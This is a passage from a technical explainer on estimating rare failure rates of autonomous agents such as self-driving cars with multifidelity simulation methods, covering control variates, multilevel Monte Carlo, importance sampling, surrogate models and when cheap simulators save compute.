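The reduction comes entirely from the covariance of I and J. If a tester ran the expensive simulator on one set of scenarios and the cheap one on another, the covariance would be zero and the correction would only add noise. In the running example with β = 0.5, the variance would rise by 40% instead of falling by 40%. Wang, Tanaka and colleagues (2025) reach the same conclusion for a chain of simulators in *Multi-Level Multi-Fidelity Methods for Path Integral and Safe Control*. Without coupling between the runs, the variance is at least as high as that of plain Monte Carlo on the most accurate simulator.

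Two runs can start from the same scenario and still be poorly paired if the tester can't control some of the randomness. Suppose that type A failures come from scenarios with a total probability of 0.00016, that each of these scenarios fails half the time, and that the two simulators use independent random numbers to determine the outcome. Both simulators' failure rates stay the same, but only 40 type A failures per million runs now occur in both, instead of 80, and the largest possible variance cut falls from 40% to 10%.

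Giving both simulators the same random seed is often not enough to keep their random events matched. If the expensive simulator draws one extra random number for its camera, every later draw shifts by one place, and the pedestrian behaves differently in the two runs. The tester can prevent this by using a separate stream of random numbers for each source of randomness. If one simulator advances in steps of half a second and the other in steps of a tenth, the random push in each long step should be the sum of the pushes in the five short steps it covers.

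Two runs may diverge even when their randomness is perfectly matched, because an agent reacts to what it observes. If the car brakes slightly later in one simulator, the driver behind also brakes later, and the car then responds to a different scene. Small differences can grow at every step until the runs share little except their starting conditions, so long runs with many interactions are the hardest to pair.

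### Multilevel Monte Carlo

Some simulators come in a whole series of accuracies. A tester may be able to run the same driving simulator with long, medium and short time steps. Multilevel Monte Carlo applies the difference identity once for each step up the series. If P₁ is the outcome at the coarsest level and P_L the outcome at the finest, then

E[P_L] = E[P₁] + E[P₂ − P₁] + E[P₃ − P₂] + … + E[P_L − P_{L−1}]

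The tester estimates each term separately. For each difference, the tester runs both levels on the same scenarios with the same random numbers. If neighbouring levels agree more closely further along the sum, the expensive differences at the end vary little and need few runs.

In a hypothetical example with three levels of simulator, the agent fails with probability 0.0001 in the finest simulator, and each level takes ten times the compute of the one before. The allocation below gives a relative error of 10%.

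| Term | Variance of one run or pair | Number | Compute, in finest-level runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse failure rate | 0.00012 | 7,000,000 runs | 70,000 |
| Medium minus coarse | 0.00004 | 1,200,000 pairs | 132,000 |
| Fine minus medium | 0.00001 | 200,000 pairs | 220,000 |
| Total | | | 422,000 |

Plain Monte Carlo would take a million runs at the finest level. The saving is modest, even though the fine and medium levels give different results only a tenth as often as the agent fails.

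Multilevel Monte Carlo fixes every coefficient at 1, so the tester has no covariance to estimate. But Pham and Gorodetsky point out that 1 is the best coefficient only when neighbouring levels are perfectly correlated. The method suits simulators that differ in a single setting, such as the time step or the fineness of a grid. Peherstorfer and colleagues explain in their survey that multilevel methods divide the work among the levels of such a series using the rates at which error and computing time change from level to level. A simulator that leaves out the camera does not belong to any such series, and the tester usually can't generate a slightly better version of it.

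Multilevel Monte Carlo is best known for saving compute when a simulator's time steps introduce an error. Halving the total error with plain Monte Carlo typically takes eight times the compute, because the tester must make four times as many runs and also shorten the steps. With multilevel Monte Carlo, it takes only four times as much if the differences between levels shrink fast enough. This condition is harder to meet with pass-or-fail outcomes, because a tiny change in a car's path can turn a near miss into a collision, and the difference between levels then jumps from 0 to 1.

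Wang and colleagues combine levels that differ in time step with levels that differ in how much of the system they simulate. In their test, five randomly moving variables must all stay above zero for one unit of time. The simplest simulation follows only the first variable, the next follows two, and so on, with the assumed compute per run rising from 1 to 1,000 units. For the same total compute, the combined method had a lower error than plain Monte Carlo, either kind of level alone, or subset simulation, a standard method for rare events. But failure is common in this system, since with their parameters the first variable alone ends below zero in about 29% of runs.

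### Sim2Val

Luo and colleagues at NVIDIA, Harvard and Stanford used control variates to transfer information from simulators to the real world. For their driving test, cars first drove on real roads. A simulator then rebuilt each recorded scene and reran the same driving software in it, generating new camera views wherever the simulated car left its original path. They paired each real drive with its reconstruction. They estimated the average distances to the nearest vehicle and from the centre of the lane.

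The second test used a four-legged robot whose controller had learnt to walk in simulation. Each scenario was a commanded velocity (forwards, sideways and turning), and the measure was how much the robot's actual velocity differed from it over two seconds.

| Test | Pairs | Extra simulated runs | Correlation | Variance cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intersections, distance to nearest vehicle | 138 | 781 | 0.995 | 82.9% |
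| Intersections, distance from lane centre | 138 | 781 | over 0.9 | 81.7% |
| Curvy roads, distance to nearest vehicle | 75 | 423 | over 0.9 | 69.5% |
| Robot, raw simulator result | 200 | 400 | 0.07 | 0.3% |
| Robot, learned mapping | 200, of which 50 for fitting | 400 | 0.62 | 5.7% |

With the simulator, the intersection estimate from 138 real drives was as precise as one from 807 real drives alone. The estimated distance moved from 10.6 to 9.6, and its standard error fell from 1.02 to 0.42. The number of simulated runs was the main limit on this improvement. At a correlation of 0.995, unlimited simulated runs would have cut the variance by 99%, but 781 extra runs for 138 pairs can cut it by only about 84%.

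The raw output of the robot's simulator was almost useless as a control variate, so Luo and colleagues trained a model to predict the real result from the simulated one and the commanded velocity. This raised the correlation with the real results from 0.07 to 0.62, which would cut the variance by about 25% if all 200 pairs could go into the estimate. But 50 of the pairs were used to train the model, and most of the gain was lost. They say that reaching the same variance without simulation would have taken 38% more real tests, but that figure compares 200 tests with 145 and leaves out the 50 used for training. Judging by the variances they report, simulation helped about as much as running 6% more real tests would have.

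A learned mapping is more attractive when it can be trained without using the pairs needed for the estimate. In a third set of tests, on the nuPlan driving dataset, road users reacted to the car in the expensive simulator but followed fixed paths in the cheap one. Luo and colleagues found that the mapping improved the correlation for one class of scenes even when trained only on other classes, which left all the pairs from that class available for the estimate. With 565 pairs at intersections and 1,320 extra cheap runs, the plain control variate cut the variance by up to 22% and the learned mapping by up to 35%. For scenes near a long vehicle, 350 pairs estimated the car's average displacement error as well as 715 expensive runs did, and the mapping reduced the number of pairs needed to 303.

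These results are for averages of mostly continuous measures, which nearly every run helps to estimate, so they are not evidence that the method works for rare failures. The correlation of 0.995 mainly describes ordinary drives. A simulator in which cars always stopped half a metre short of a collision could have an equally high correlation for distance but none for collisions. The nuPlan measure closest to a failure rate was how often the time to collision fell below one second, and its raw correlation at intersections was only about 0.43. Luo and colleagues stress that measuring the tails and targeting known failure modes are also critical, but leave tail risk to future work.

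### Adding importance sampling

For rare failures, a control variate is more useful in combination with importance sampling. The tester draws m scenarios from a proposal q, runs each in both simulators, and draws k more from q for the cheap simulator alone. With w(x) as the importance weight, the estimator is

estimate = (1/m) Σₘ [ I(xᵢ) − βJ(xᵢ) ] w(xᵢ) + (β/k) Σ_k J(xⱼ) w(xⱼ)

The estimate is unbiased for a fixed β if q is above zero wherever an expensive failure is possible. Both sums omit any cheap failures that q can't produce, so the omissions cancel. If the cheap failure rate comes from another source, q must cover the cheap failures as well. Estimators like this one, which also estimate the cheap average, are called approximate control variates.

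The proposal from the first section draws from a set of scenarios with probability 0.001 that contains every failure in the running example. If the set also contains every false alarm, 10% of its scenarios fail in the expensive simulator, 16% fail in the cheap one and 8% fail in both. Importance sampling alone needed about 900 expensive runs for a 10% error. With a control variate and 12,000 extra cheap runs, about 610 are enough. Including the cheap runs, the total compute equals about 740 expensive runs, 18% less than importance sampling alone.

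The control variate reduces the error less when the proposal closely matches the distribution of the cheap simulator's failures. If every drawn scenario fails in the cheap simulator and all have the same weight, the J terms are constant and cancel exactly. Pham and Gorodetsky showed this with a normally distributed variable that counted as a failure above 3 in the expensive model and above 2.8 in the cheap one. As they moved the proposal closer to covering only the values above 2.8, the benefit of the control variate fell to zero. The control variate helps more with a broad proposal, which a tester may want anyway to find failures that the cheap simulator misses.

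They compared their estimator with the multifidelity importance sampling of Peherstorfer and colleagues (2016), using the same proposal and the same total compute. They tested both on the normal variable, a beam of uneven stiffness and a metal plate under random loads, where the expensive models took 30, 11 and 37 times the compute of the cheap ones. Their estimator's variance was up to 50% lower. The control variate helped even in the beam problem, where the cheap model failed 19 times as often as the expensive one, so at least 94% of its failures were false alarms.

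Each comparison used around 300,000 to 500,000 expensive runs to measure the variances accurately, many more than importance sampling should need. The comparisons leave out the compute for building the proposal, since all the methods shared it. Some of the results also rely on a failure rate for the cheap runs that was estimated from a very large extra sample, which did not count toward the budget. The gain was smaller when the runs used to estimate that rate did count.

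### Avoiding the covariance

The best coefficient depends on a covariance that is hard to estimate from a few hundred runs. Chakroborty, Dhulipala and Shields (2024), in *Covariance-free Bi-fidelity Control Variates Importance Sampling for Rare Event Reliability Analysis*, choose a different coefficient that makes the estimate very simple. They make two importance sampling estimates from the same scenarios, one of the expensive failure rate and one of the cheap rate, and use their ratio as β. The correction then reduces to

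estimate = (separate estimate of the cheap failure rate) × (expensive estimate / cheap estimate)

If the paired runs give a failure probability of 0.00011 for the expensive simulator and 0.00017 for the cheap one, and a larger cheap sample gives 0.00016, the estimate is 0.00016 × 0.00011/0.00017, or about 0.000104. This still counts type B failures if the proposal reaches them, because they are part of the expensive estimate. The ratio has a small bias, which shrinks as the number of runs grows.

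The ratio also makes the proposal easier to use. The proposal multiplies the stated density by a smooth curve that is near 1 where the cheap model fails and near 0 where it is clearly safe. The resulting density has an unknown normalizing constant, like the Z in Cheng and Doostan's method, but this constant appears in both estimates and cancels in the ratio.

Chakroborty and colleagues prioritize ease of use over the lowest possible variance, and report an efficiency comparable to that of existing methods that combine the two techniques. The simpler coefficient's effect on variance depends on the cheap simulator's recall. With plain sampling in the running example, the ratio settles at 0.0001/0.00016, or 0.625, while the best value is 0.5. The variance therefore falls by 37.5% instead of 40%. For rare failures, the ratio equals precision divided by recall, while the best coefficient equals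 precision. If recall is below one half, the ratio is more than twice the best coefficient, and the correction increases the variance. Chakroborty and colleagues provide a diagnostic that shows when the variance is not falling and requires no extra runs.

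## When can a fitted model replace some of the expensive runs?

Importance sampling and control variates both count failures that occur in expensive runs. A tester can avoid many more of these runs by fitting a surrogate model to the runs made so far and using it to predict the outcomes of millions of new scenarios. The estimated failure rate is the share of these scenarios that the model predicts will fail. Each prediction takes little compute, so the tester can make enough of them that sampling error hardly matters. The accuracy of the estimate then depends on whether the model is right about which scenarios fail.

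Most surrogates predict a safety margin, such as the smallest gap between car and pedestrian, and count a margin below zero as a failure. Even a run that passes then carries information, because it shows how close the agent came to failing. The usual model is a Gaussian process, which assumes that similar scenarios have similar margins. Suppose margins average a metres with a standard deviation of τ, and the only run so far had a margin of y. If a new scenario's margin has correlation r with that run's margin, then

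predicted margin = a + r(y − a), with standard deviation τ√(1 − r²)

The correlation r between two scenarios is near 1 when they are almost identical and falls towards 0 as they become less alike. With a = 5, τ = 3 and y = 2, a scenario with r = 0.9 has a predicted margin of 2.3 metres and a standard deviation of 1.3, so its chance of failure is about 4%. At r = 0.99, the prediction is 2.0 metres with a standard deviation of 0.4, and the chance of failure is practically zero. With many runs, the same calculation uses the correlations between all of them.

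### Accurate on average, wrong about failures

An error in a predicted margin changes the estimated failure rate only if it turns a pass into a failure or the reverse. Gao and Karniadakis (2026) note in *Proposal-Guided Greedy Surrogate Refinement for PDE-Driven High-Dimensional Rare-Event Estimation* that this requires an error at least as large as the true margin. If the car stops ten metres short and the model predicts eight, the result is still a pass. If it stops only 10 centimetres short, an error of 20 centimetres can turn the pass into a predicted failure.

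A surrogate can be accurate on average but useless for estimating failures. Suppose an agent fails with probability 0.0001, and a surrogate predicts every margin perfectly except in the failing scenarios, where its prediction is a metre too high. Its root-mean-square error is √0.0001 metres, or one centimetre. If every failure misses the limit by less than a metre, the surrogate predicts no failures and the estimated failure rate is zero.

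Li and Xiu showed in *Evaluation of failure probability via surrogate models* (2010) that sampling from a surrogate can give a wrong failure rate no matter how accurate the surrogate is. This can happen when many scenarios lie exactly on the boundary between success and failure. Suppose a controller caps a car's speed at exactly 50 km/h, and any higher speed counts as a failure. A surrogate that predicts 50.001 km/h for runs at the cap is off by only 0.001 km/h, but it misclassifies all of those runs as failures.

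Gao and Karniadakis prove a bound for less extreme cases. If the probability of a margin within t of zero is at most proportional to t, the probability that the surrogate misclassifies a scenario is at most proportional to its root-mean-square error raised to the power of two thirds. Cutting the error to an eighth therefore cuts the bound to a quarter. The error and the probabilities are defined over the distribution from which the tester draws scenarios, so greater accuracy outside that distribution doesn't lower the bound.

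Li and Xiu's remedy is a hybrid method that uses the surrogate where the outcome is clear and the expensive model near the boundary. Suppose the surrogate's predicted margin is never wrong by more than half a metre, and 500 of a million scenarios have predicted margins within half a metre of zero. Running those 500 in the expensive simulator and using the surrogate for the rest gives exactly the same estimate as running all million in the expensive simulator. The tester rarely knows the largest error, but can start with the scenarios closest to the predicted boundary and work outwards until the estimate stops changing. This will not find a failure region that the surrogate places far from the boundary.

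### Choosing the next run

Spreading the training runs evenly over all scenarios puts very few of them near a rare failure. Cole, Gramacy and colleagues (2021), in *Entropy-based adaptive design for contour finding and estimating reliability*, therefore choose each run by how uncertain its outcome is. If the surrogate gives scenario x a failure chance of P(x), the uncertainty is the entropy

−P log P − (1 − P) log(1 − P)

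which is highest when P is one half. Their search compares the entropy at a few dozen scattered scenarios, starts from the highest and climbs to a nearby peak. Because the scattered scenarios are random, the search does not always climb the same peak, which helps it find separate failure regions.

They used these surrogates to build proposals for the multifidelity importance sampling of Peherstorfer and colleagues, and tested them on two artificial functions with several separate failure regions. One function had three variables and a failure probability of 0.00019, and the other had six variables and a probability of 0.00001. Each test used 1,000 expensive runs, 200 or 500 of them for training. With evenly spread training runs, the surrogate often predicted few or no failures, and the estimate came out as zero. With training runs chosen by entropy, the estimates centred on the true values.

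A cautious tester can also count a scenario as a failure when its predicted margin is within 1.645 standard deviations of the limit. With the evenly trained surrogates, this often avoided an estimate of zero, although the results still varied widely. The extra false alarms do not bias the estimate because they only affect the proposal.

Cole and colleagues also estimated how often a rock would hit the torso of a NASA spacesuit with more than a permitted force. Four variables described the impact, and each simulation took 18 hours on ten processor cores. They used 200 runs to train the surrogate and 250 for importance sampling. Their confidence interval was narrower than those from evenly spread training runs or plain Monte Carlo. But all three intervals overlapped and the true rate is unknown, so it's unclear which estimate was closest.

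### Choosing the simulator as well

In *An adaptive multi-fidelity sampling framework for safety analysis of connected and automated vehicles*, Gong, Feng and Pan (2022) choose both the next scenario and the simulator in which to run it. They studied cut-ins, where another car changes lanes directly in front of the automated one. They describe each cut-in by the gap between the cars at that moment and how fast the gap is changing, and take the distribution of these two values from 414,770 cut-ins in recorded everyday driving. After cutting in, the other car keeps a constant speed of 20 metres per second, and a run fails if the gap drops below three metres within ten seconds.

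Both simulators ran the same driver model, an equation that sets the automated car's acceleration from its speed, the gap to the car ahead and the closing speed. One advanced in steps of 0.2 seconds, and the other in steps of 0.5, 1, 2 or 5 seconds. Gong and colleagues assumed that compute is proportional to the number of steps, so a run with one-second steps takes a fifth of the compute of a run with 0.2-second steps.

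The surrogate is a two-level Gaussian process. It models the expensive margin as the cheap margin plus a difference, much like the identity behind control variates, with a separate Gaussian process for each part. Cheap runs show how the margin varies across scenarios, and expensive runs show where the cheap simulator is wrong. If the difference changes slowly across scenarios, a few expensive runs are enough to learn it.

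To choose the next run, they measure the remaining uncertainty about the failure rate as

U = ∫ √( P(x)(1 − P(x)) ) π(x) dx

A scenario with a 50% chance of failure contributes 0.5 times its density to U, while one with a 1% chance contributes only 0.1 times its density. For each scenario and simulator, the method calculates how much a run would reduce U if the result matched the current prediction. It then divides that reduction by the compute the run needs and picks the run with the highest ratio. In a typical repetition, this rule spread the low-compute runs widely and placed most of the high-compute runs near the boundary.

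The table gives the compute needed to bring the middle 70% of repeated estimates within 10% of the true failure rate.

| Cheap simulator's time step | Cost ratio, expensive to cheap | Failure rate in the cheap simulator | Cheap runs per expensive run | Compute, in expensive runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 82 |
| 0.5 s | 2.5 | 0.00138 | 6.6 | 42 |
| 1 s | 5 | 0.00120 | 6.2 | 38 |
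| 2 s | 10 | 0.00111 | 8.2 | 39 |
| 5 s | 25 | 0.00473 | 4.1 | over 60 |

At the true rate of 0.00149, plain Monte Carlo would need about 72,000 runs for the same accuracy. Most of the saving therefore comes from the surrogate, and a good cheap simulator roughly halves what remains. If one expensive run counts as five cheap ones, the total of 38 corresponds to around 18 expensive runs and 100 cheap ones.

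The simulator with two-second steps gave a failure rate 25% too low, yet it saved as much compute as one that was 8% off, because the surrogate could learn the difference and each run took so little compute. Five-second steps were coarse enough to produce a region of false accidents, and the 200 low-fidelity runs at the start of each test skewed the surrogate's predictions. The selection rule then chose fewer low-fidelity runs for each high-fidelity one, even though runs with five-second steps took the least compute.

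In a separate test without a cheap simulator, where failure meant a gap below zero, the method needed 83 runs. Gong and colleagues compare this with 121 runs for an earlier importance sampling method, which also used a cheap model whose runs were not counted. All these results are for a smooth equation with two variables. They show that the selection rule works, but not how well a simple driving simulator predicts failures in a realistic one.

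### Correcting the surrogate with real runs

A surrogate's mistakes bias the estimate, and the tester can try to remove this bias with the expensive runs. Renganathan and Booth (2026), in *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation*, use the same runs to train a Gaussian process, build a proposal and correct the result. Their method repeats four steps:

1. Fit the surrogate to all expensive runs so far.
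2. Build a proposal that favours scenarios with a high predicted chance of failure.
3. Mix in a share of the stated distribution, which shrinks as the test goes on.
4. Draw a small batch of scenarios from this mixture and run them in the expensive simulator.

The estimate combines importance sampling with a control variate, as in the previous section, but with β = 1 and the surrogate's predictions in place of the cheap results. It is the surrogate's own failure rate, computed from a very large number of predictions, plus a correction called the residual. The residual is the weighted average of the expensive result minus the surrogate's prediction for the same run. Each weight is the stated density divided by the average density of all the proposals used so far, so runs from early batches still count.

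| Test problem | Variables | Failure probability | Expensive runs until the estimate settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herbie function | 2 | 0.002 | about 100 |
| Herbie function, higher limit | 2 | 0.00009 | about 200 |
| Four-branch function | 2 | 0.023 and 0.0007 | a few hundred |
| Beam bending under a load | 4 | 0.00035 | about 75 |
| Shaft under bending and twisting | 5 | 0.0000047 | under 100 |

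Plain Monte Carlo needs about 21 million runs to estimate the shaft's failure probability with a 10% error. The number of runs a surrogate needs depends mainly on how hard the failure boundary is to trace, so rarer failures do not always take more runs. Renganathan and Booth call the beam and the shaft real-world experiments, but both are short formulas with smooth boundaries.

Renganathan and Booth say that the residual removes the surrogate's bias, but this requires runs that were not used to fit the surrogate. Their formulas use a Gaussian process without a noise term, which passes exactly through every run used to fit it. The residual on those runs is therefore zero, however wrong the surrogate is elsewhere. The good results in the table are evidence that the surrogate was accurate, but not that the correction works.

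The tester can avoid this problem by comparing each new batch with the surrogate fitted before that batch. Suppose that surrogate gives a failure rate of 0.00008. In 50 new runs, two fail where it predicted a pass, each with an importance weight of 0.0005, and none pass where it predicted a failure. The residual is 2 × 0.0005/50, or 0.00002, which raises the estimate to 0.0001. This correction is unbiased if the proposal could sample every possible failure.

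Renganathan and Booth prove that their method eventually explores every region, because the share of each batch drawn from the stated distribution shrinks slowly enough. In a short test, though, the method may never reach an unexpected failure. The share is 0.3 divided by a power of the batch number. If the power is one half, 100 batches of five contain only about 28 such draws, which together have about a 0.3% chance of hitting a failure region whose probability is 0.0001. In practice, the method finds most failure regions because the margins around them already indicate that failure is near.

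### A hundred variables

Gao and Karniadakis replace the Gaussian process with a neural network that first compresses 100 variables to 10 numbers. As the proposal moves towards the failures, they draw 10,000 candidate scenarios from it and select 70 for expensive runs, using a score that favours candidates close to the predicted boundary and different from the runs already made. The final estimate uses the network without a residual correction, so any remaining misclassification biases the estimate.

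In tests on three heat and diffusion problems with 100 variables and failure probabilities between 0.00006 and 0.00014, the method's estimates were on average within 3% of the reference values. Choosing the extra runs at random from the same candidates gave estimates that were 22% to 63% too low.

With a surrogate, the importance sampling method reportedly needed about 220 expensive runs per estimate, compared with about 4,200 without one. But the 220 include only a fiftieth of the 512 initial training runs, because all 50 repetitions shared them. A tester who makes one estimate needs about 720 runs, so the surrogate reduces the number of runs by a factor of roughly 6, not 19. The reported scatter between repetitions also doesn't include the variation that different initial runs would cause.

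AK-MCS, a standard method that combines a Gaussian process with plain Monte Carlo, was also tried on the diffusion problem. It stops when every sampled scenario is at least two standard deviations from the predicted boundary. It already met this condition after the 220 initial runs, and it estimated a failure rate of zero. The Gaussian process had not found the boundary at all, so its uncertainty estimates did not reveal the error.

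A hundred variables were manageable partly because the outcome varied smoothly. In the diffusion problem, the outcome is a weighted average of the material's resistance along a line, so many small variations cancel out. The outcome of an agent's run varies less smoothly, because a single gust or sensor error at the wrong moment can change the rest of the run.

### Jumps and random outcomes

Trying every combination of ten values per variable takes 100 runs with two variables and 100,000 with five. Selecting runs near the boundary helps, but each added variable makes the boundary harder to trace. Renganathan and Booth acknowledge that both the Gaussian process and their way of building the proposal scale poorly with the number of variables. The computing time to fit a standard Gaussian process also grows with the cube of the number of runs, so ten times as many runs take about a thousand times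 as long to fit.

An agent's choices can also make the margin jump. For example, a car may wait at one gap in oncoming traffic, staying ten metres away from it, but turn at a slightly larger gap and clear the traffic by half a metre. A smooth surrogate predicts a gradual change between the two margins, so it is wrong on both sides of the jump. Renganathan and Booth warn that discontinuities may slow their method down, and that it does not directly handle discrete variables such as the type of road surface. If the test records only pass or fail, the surrogate also has no margins to learn from, so when the first 200 runs all pass, they don't show which conditions came closer to failure.

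Random outcomes cause a different error. Cole and colleagues assume that repeating a run gives the same result, and the driver model of Gong and colleagues is also deterministic. Suppose instead that chance events make each scenario's margin vary between runs, following a normal distribution with a mean of 3.7 metres and a standard deviation of one metre. The agent then fails about once in 10,000 runs. A surrogate that perfectly predicts the average margin gives a failure rate of zero, because every scenario's average is above zero.

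Treating the random seed as another scenario variable makes the outcome repeatable but doesn't help the surrogate, since neighbouring seeds have nothing in common. The tester has to model the spread of margins in each scenario as well as their average:

p = ∫ Φ( −m(x)/s(x) ) π(x) dx

Here m(x) and s(x) are the average and standard deviation of the margin over repeated runs of scenario x, and Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. More runs make the estimates of m and s more accurate but do not reduce s itself. The formula also assumes that margins stay normally distributed out to 3.7 standard deviations below their average, and a few hundred runs are too few to check that.

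## How closely must the cheap and expensive results agree?

Cheap runs use compute that could have gone to additional expensive runs. Whether a control variate is worth using depends on the cost ratio c and the correlation ρ. The cost ratio is the compute for one cheap run divided by the compute for one expensive run, which is 0.01 in the running example. The correlation measures how closely the two results follow each other when both simulators run the same scenarios.

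### Splitting the budget

Suppose the tester makes n expensive runs and N cheap ones, and the cheap runs include all n scenarios that also ran in the expensive simulator. With the best coefficient, the variance formula for control variates can be rewritten as

variance = Var(I) × [ (1 − ρ²)/n + ρ²/N ]

The total compute, counted in expensive runs, is n + cN. An extra unit of compute lowers the variance in proportion to (1 − ρ²)/n² if it goes into expensive runs, and in proportion to ρ²/(cN²) if it goes into cheap ones. At the best split these are equal, so

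N/n = √( ρ² / (c(1 − ρ²)) )

With this split, the variance divided by that of plain Monte Carlo on the same total compute is

variance ratio = ( √(1 − ρ²) + √(cρ²) )²

In the running example ρ² is 0.4, so the best split is about eight cheap runs for each expensive one, and the ratio is 0.70. The control variate cuts the variance of a paired run by 40%, but the overall saving is only 30% once the compute for the cheap runs is included. Reaching a relative error of 10% takes about 649,000 expensive runs and 5.3 million cheap ones. Together these use as much compute as 702,000 expensive runs, compared with a million for plain Monte Carlo.

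The split does not have to be exact. Anything from four to 20 cheap runs per expensive run still saves at least 25%. *Combining multiple observational data sources to estimate causal effects* (2018) gives the same rule for studies that record a few variables for everyone and an expensive one for a subsample. The two sample sizes should be inversely proportional to the square roots of their costs, and the expensive sample should be larger when the cheap data are less informative.

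In their survey, Peherstorfer and colleagues give the variance ratio for any number of cheap models and stress that the value of each depends on the others. Suppose the tester in the running example also has a medium simulator that takes a tenth of the compute of the expensive one per run, with a squared correlation of 0.8. Used alone, it saves 47% of the compute. Adding the original cheap simulator, which saves 30% by itself, raises the saving to only 50%.

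### The break-even correlation

A control variate breaks even when the variance ratio is 1, which means √(1 − ρ²) = 1 − ρ√c. Squaring both sides gives 1 − ρ² = 1 − 2ρ√c + cρ², and therefore

ρ = 2√c / (1 + c)

The table gives this correlation for several cost ratios, along with the correlations that would cut the compute to a half or a tenth.

| Cheap runs for the compute of one expensive run | To break even | To halve the compute | To cut it to a tenth |
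|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.78 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.57 | 0.91 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.98 | impossible |
| 1.8 | 0.96 | impossible | impossible |

Even with perfect agreement, the ratio cannot fall below c, so a simulator that is 1.8 times faster cannot halve the compute. Its results must also agree almost perfectly with those of the expensive simulator before it saves any compute.

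Large savings require a very high correlation between the cheap and expensive results. If a cheap run takes 1/100 of the compute of an expensive one, a correlation of 0.99 cuts the total compute by a factor of 17, while 0.95 cuts it by 6 and 0.85 by less than 3. *Multifidelity Monte Carlo for Efficient Estimation of Drag-Coefficient Statistics* (2026), a study of satellites in the upper atmosphere, notes that even a moderate decrease in correlation can remove most of the gain. It adds that a biased cheap model can still be useful if its output rises and falls with that of the expensive one. For example, a constant error in a drag coefficient is harmless because it leaves the correlation unchanged. With pass-or-fail results, however, a constant error in the safety margin matters because it changes which runs count as failures.

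### Recall times precision

For rare failures, the correlation follows directly from the recall and precision of the cheap simulator. Let p be the expensive failure rate, p_c the cheap one, and b the probability that a scenario fails in both. Then

ρ² = (b − p p_c)² / [ p(1 − p) p_c(1 − p_c) ]

When failures are rare, 1 − p and 1 − p_c are close to 1. The product p p_c is also negligible unless the simulators share hardly any failures. In the running example it is 0.000000016, while b is 0.00008. This leaves

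ρ² ≈ b² / (p p_c) = (b/p) × (b/p_c) = recall × precision

With a recall of 0.8 and a precision of 0.5, ρ² is 0.4. Cutting the variance to a tenth requires ρ² = 0.9 even if cheap runs cost nothing, so recall and precision would have to be about 0.95 each. If a cheap run costs 1/100 as much as an expensive one, they would have to be nearly 0.98 each.

The formula also shows why an overall agreement rate is a poor guide: it doesn't compare how common disagreements are with how common failures are. In the running example, the cheap and expensive simulators give the same result in 99.99% of scenarios, but a cheap simulator that never showed a failure would match the expensive one just as often.

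AI developers have a similar problem when they grade a model's outputs with a cheap automatic rater and check some of the grades with a human or a larger model. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, derive the best share of outputs to check. They use the cheap rating in full, with a coefficient of 1. Their rule is to check only some of the outputs if the cheap rater's mean squared error is less than 1/(1 + c) of the variance of the expensive rating, and to check all of them otherwise. For rare pass-or-fail results, the mean squared error is the chance of a disagreement and the variance is nearly p, so disagreements must be at least slightly rarer than failures to justify checking only some outputs. In the running example they are equally common, so the rule is to check every output.

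This condition assumes that the cheap rater grades every output anyway. A tester who could skip the cheap runs needs closer agreement to break even. With a coefficient of 1, the chance of disagreement must be below p(1 − c)²/(1 + c)². If the agent fails 100 times in a million runs and cheap runs are 100 times faster, the simulators can disagree in at most 96 of those million scenarios. The limit falls to 36 when cheap runs are four times faster, and to eight when they are 1.8 times faster.

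### Unequal failure rates

The simulators can't share more failures than the one that fails less often produces. Since b is at most the smaller of p and p_c,

ρ² ≤ (smaller failure rate) / (larger failure rate)

In the running example, the agent fails 1.6 times as often in the cheap simulator as in the expensive one, so ρ² could not exceed 0.625 even if the cheap simulator reproduced every real failure. The tester can calculate this ceiling from the two failure rates, without any paired runs.

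The cut-in tests by Gong, Feng and Pan, which compared simulators with different time steps, show how low the ceiling can be. The true failure rate in these tests was 0.00149. The last column assumes the highest correlation that the failure rates allow, so a real control variate would save less.

| Cheap simulator's time step | Failure rate | Cost ratio | Highest possible ρ² | Largest possible saving |
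|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 0.00138 | 1/2.5 | 0.93 | 22% |
| 1 s | 0.00120 | 1/5 | 0.81 | 29% |
| 2 s | 0.00111 | 1/10 | 0.74 | 39% |
| 5 s | 0.00473 | 1/25 | 0.32 | 12% |

Their surrogate saved more with the same simulators because it used the size of the margin in every run.

A tester can raise the ceiling by giving the cheap simulator its own failure threshold. If the five-second simulator counted only the most serious third or so of its failures, the two rates would match and the ceiling would be 1. The actual correlation might still be low, because the cases it still counts might not be the ones that fail in the expensive test. For importance sampling, the tester would usually loosen the threshold instead, so that near misses also count.

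### Importance sampling needs recall more than precision

Recall and precision affect the correlation equally, so missed failures and false alarms do equal harm to a control variate. Their effects on importance sampling are very different. The table compares three cheap simulators, each using 1/100 as much compute per run as the expensive one, for an agent with p = 0.0001. In the simplest form of importance sampling, used here, the tester reruns every failure from the cheap simulator in the expensive one. The table gives the compute needed for a relative sampling error of 10%, measured in runs of the expensive simulator.

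| Recall | Precision | Compute with a control variate | Compute when rerunning cheap failures | Rate found by rerunning cheap failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 961,000 | 11,000 | 0.0001 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 702,000 | 12,700 | 0.00008 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 961,000 | 100,000 | 0.00001 |

A simulator that gives nine false alarms for every real failure cuts the compute for importance sampling by a factor of about 90. If the simulator instead gives no false alarms but misses nine failures in ten, importance sampling gives an estimate that is 90% too low. Using either simulator as a control variate saves very little compute, but the estimate remains centred on the true rate.

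Chaudhuri and Willcox similarly recommend control variates when the cheap model is accurate across all scenarios, and importance sampling when the result depends on a small region. Rare failures usually fit the second description.

### Close agreement on ordinary runs

Developers often compare simulators by continuous measures such as speed, distance or pressure, because every run gives a value. *Multi-fidelity estimators for coronary circulation models under clinically-informed data uncertainty* (2019) reports correlations above 0.9 between a detailed model of blood flow in the heart's arteries and simpler models, but cautions that highly correlated results may not agree closely.

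Two simulators' margins can be highly correlated even when their failures are not. Suppose the margins follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.9, and the agent fails in one of every 10,000 runs in each simulator. Only about 36% of the failures in the expensive simulator also occur in the cheap one. Recall and precision are both about 0.36, so ρ² is about 0.13 for failures, compared with 0.81 for margins. Even unlimited cheap runs would reduce the variance of the estimated failure rate by only about 13%.

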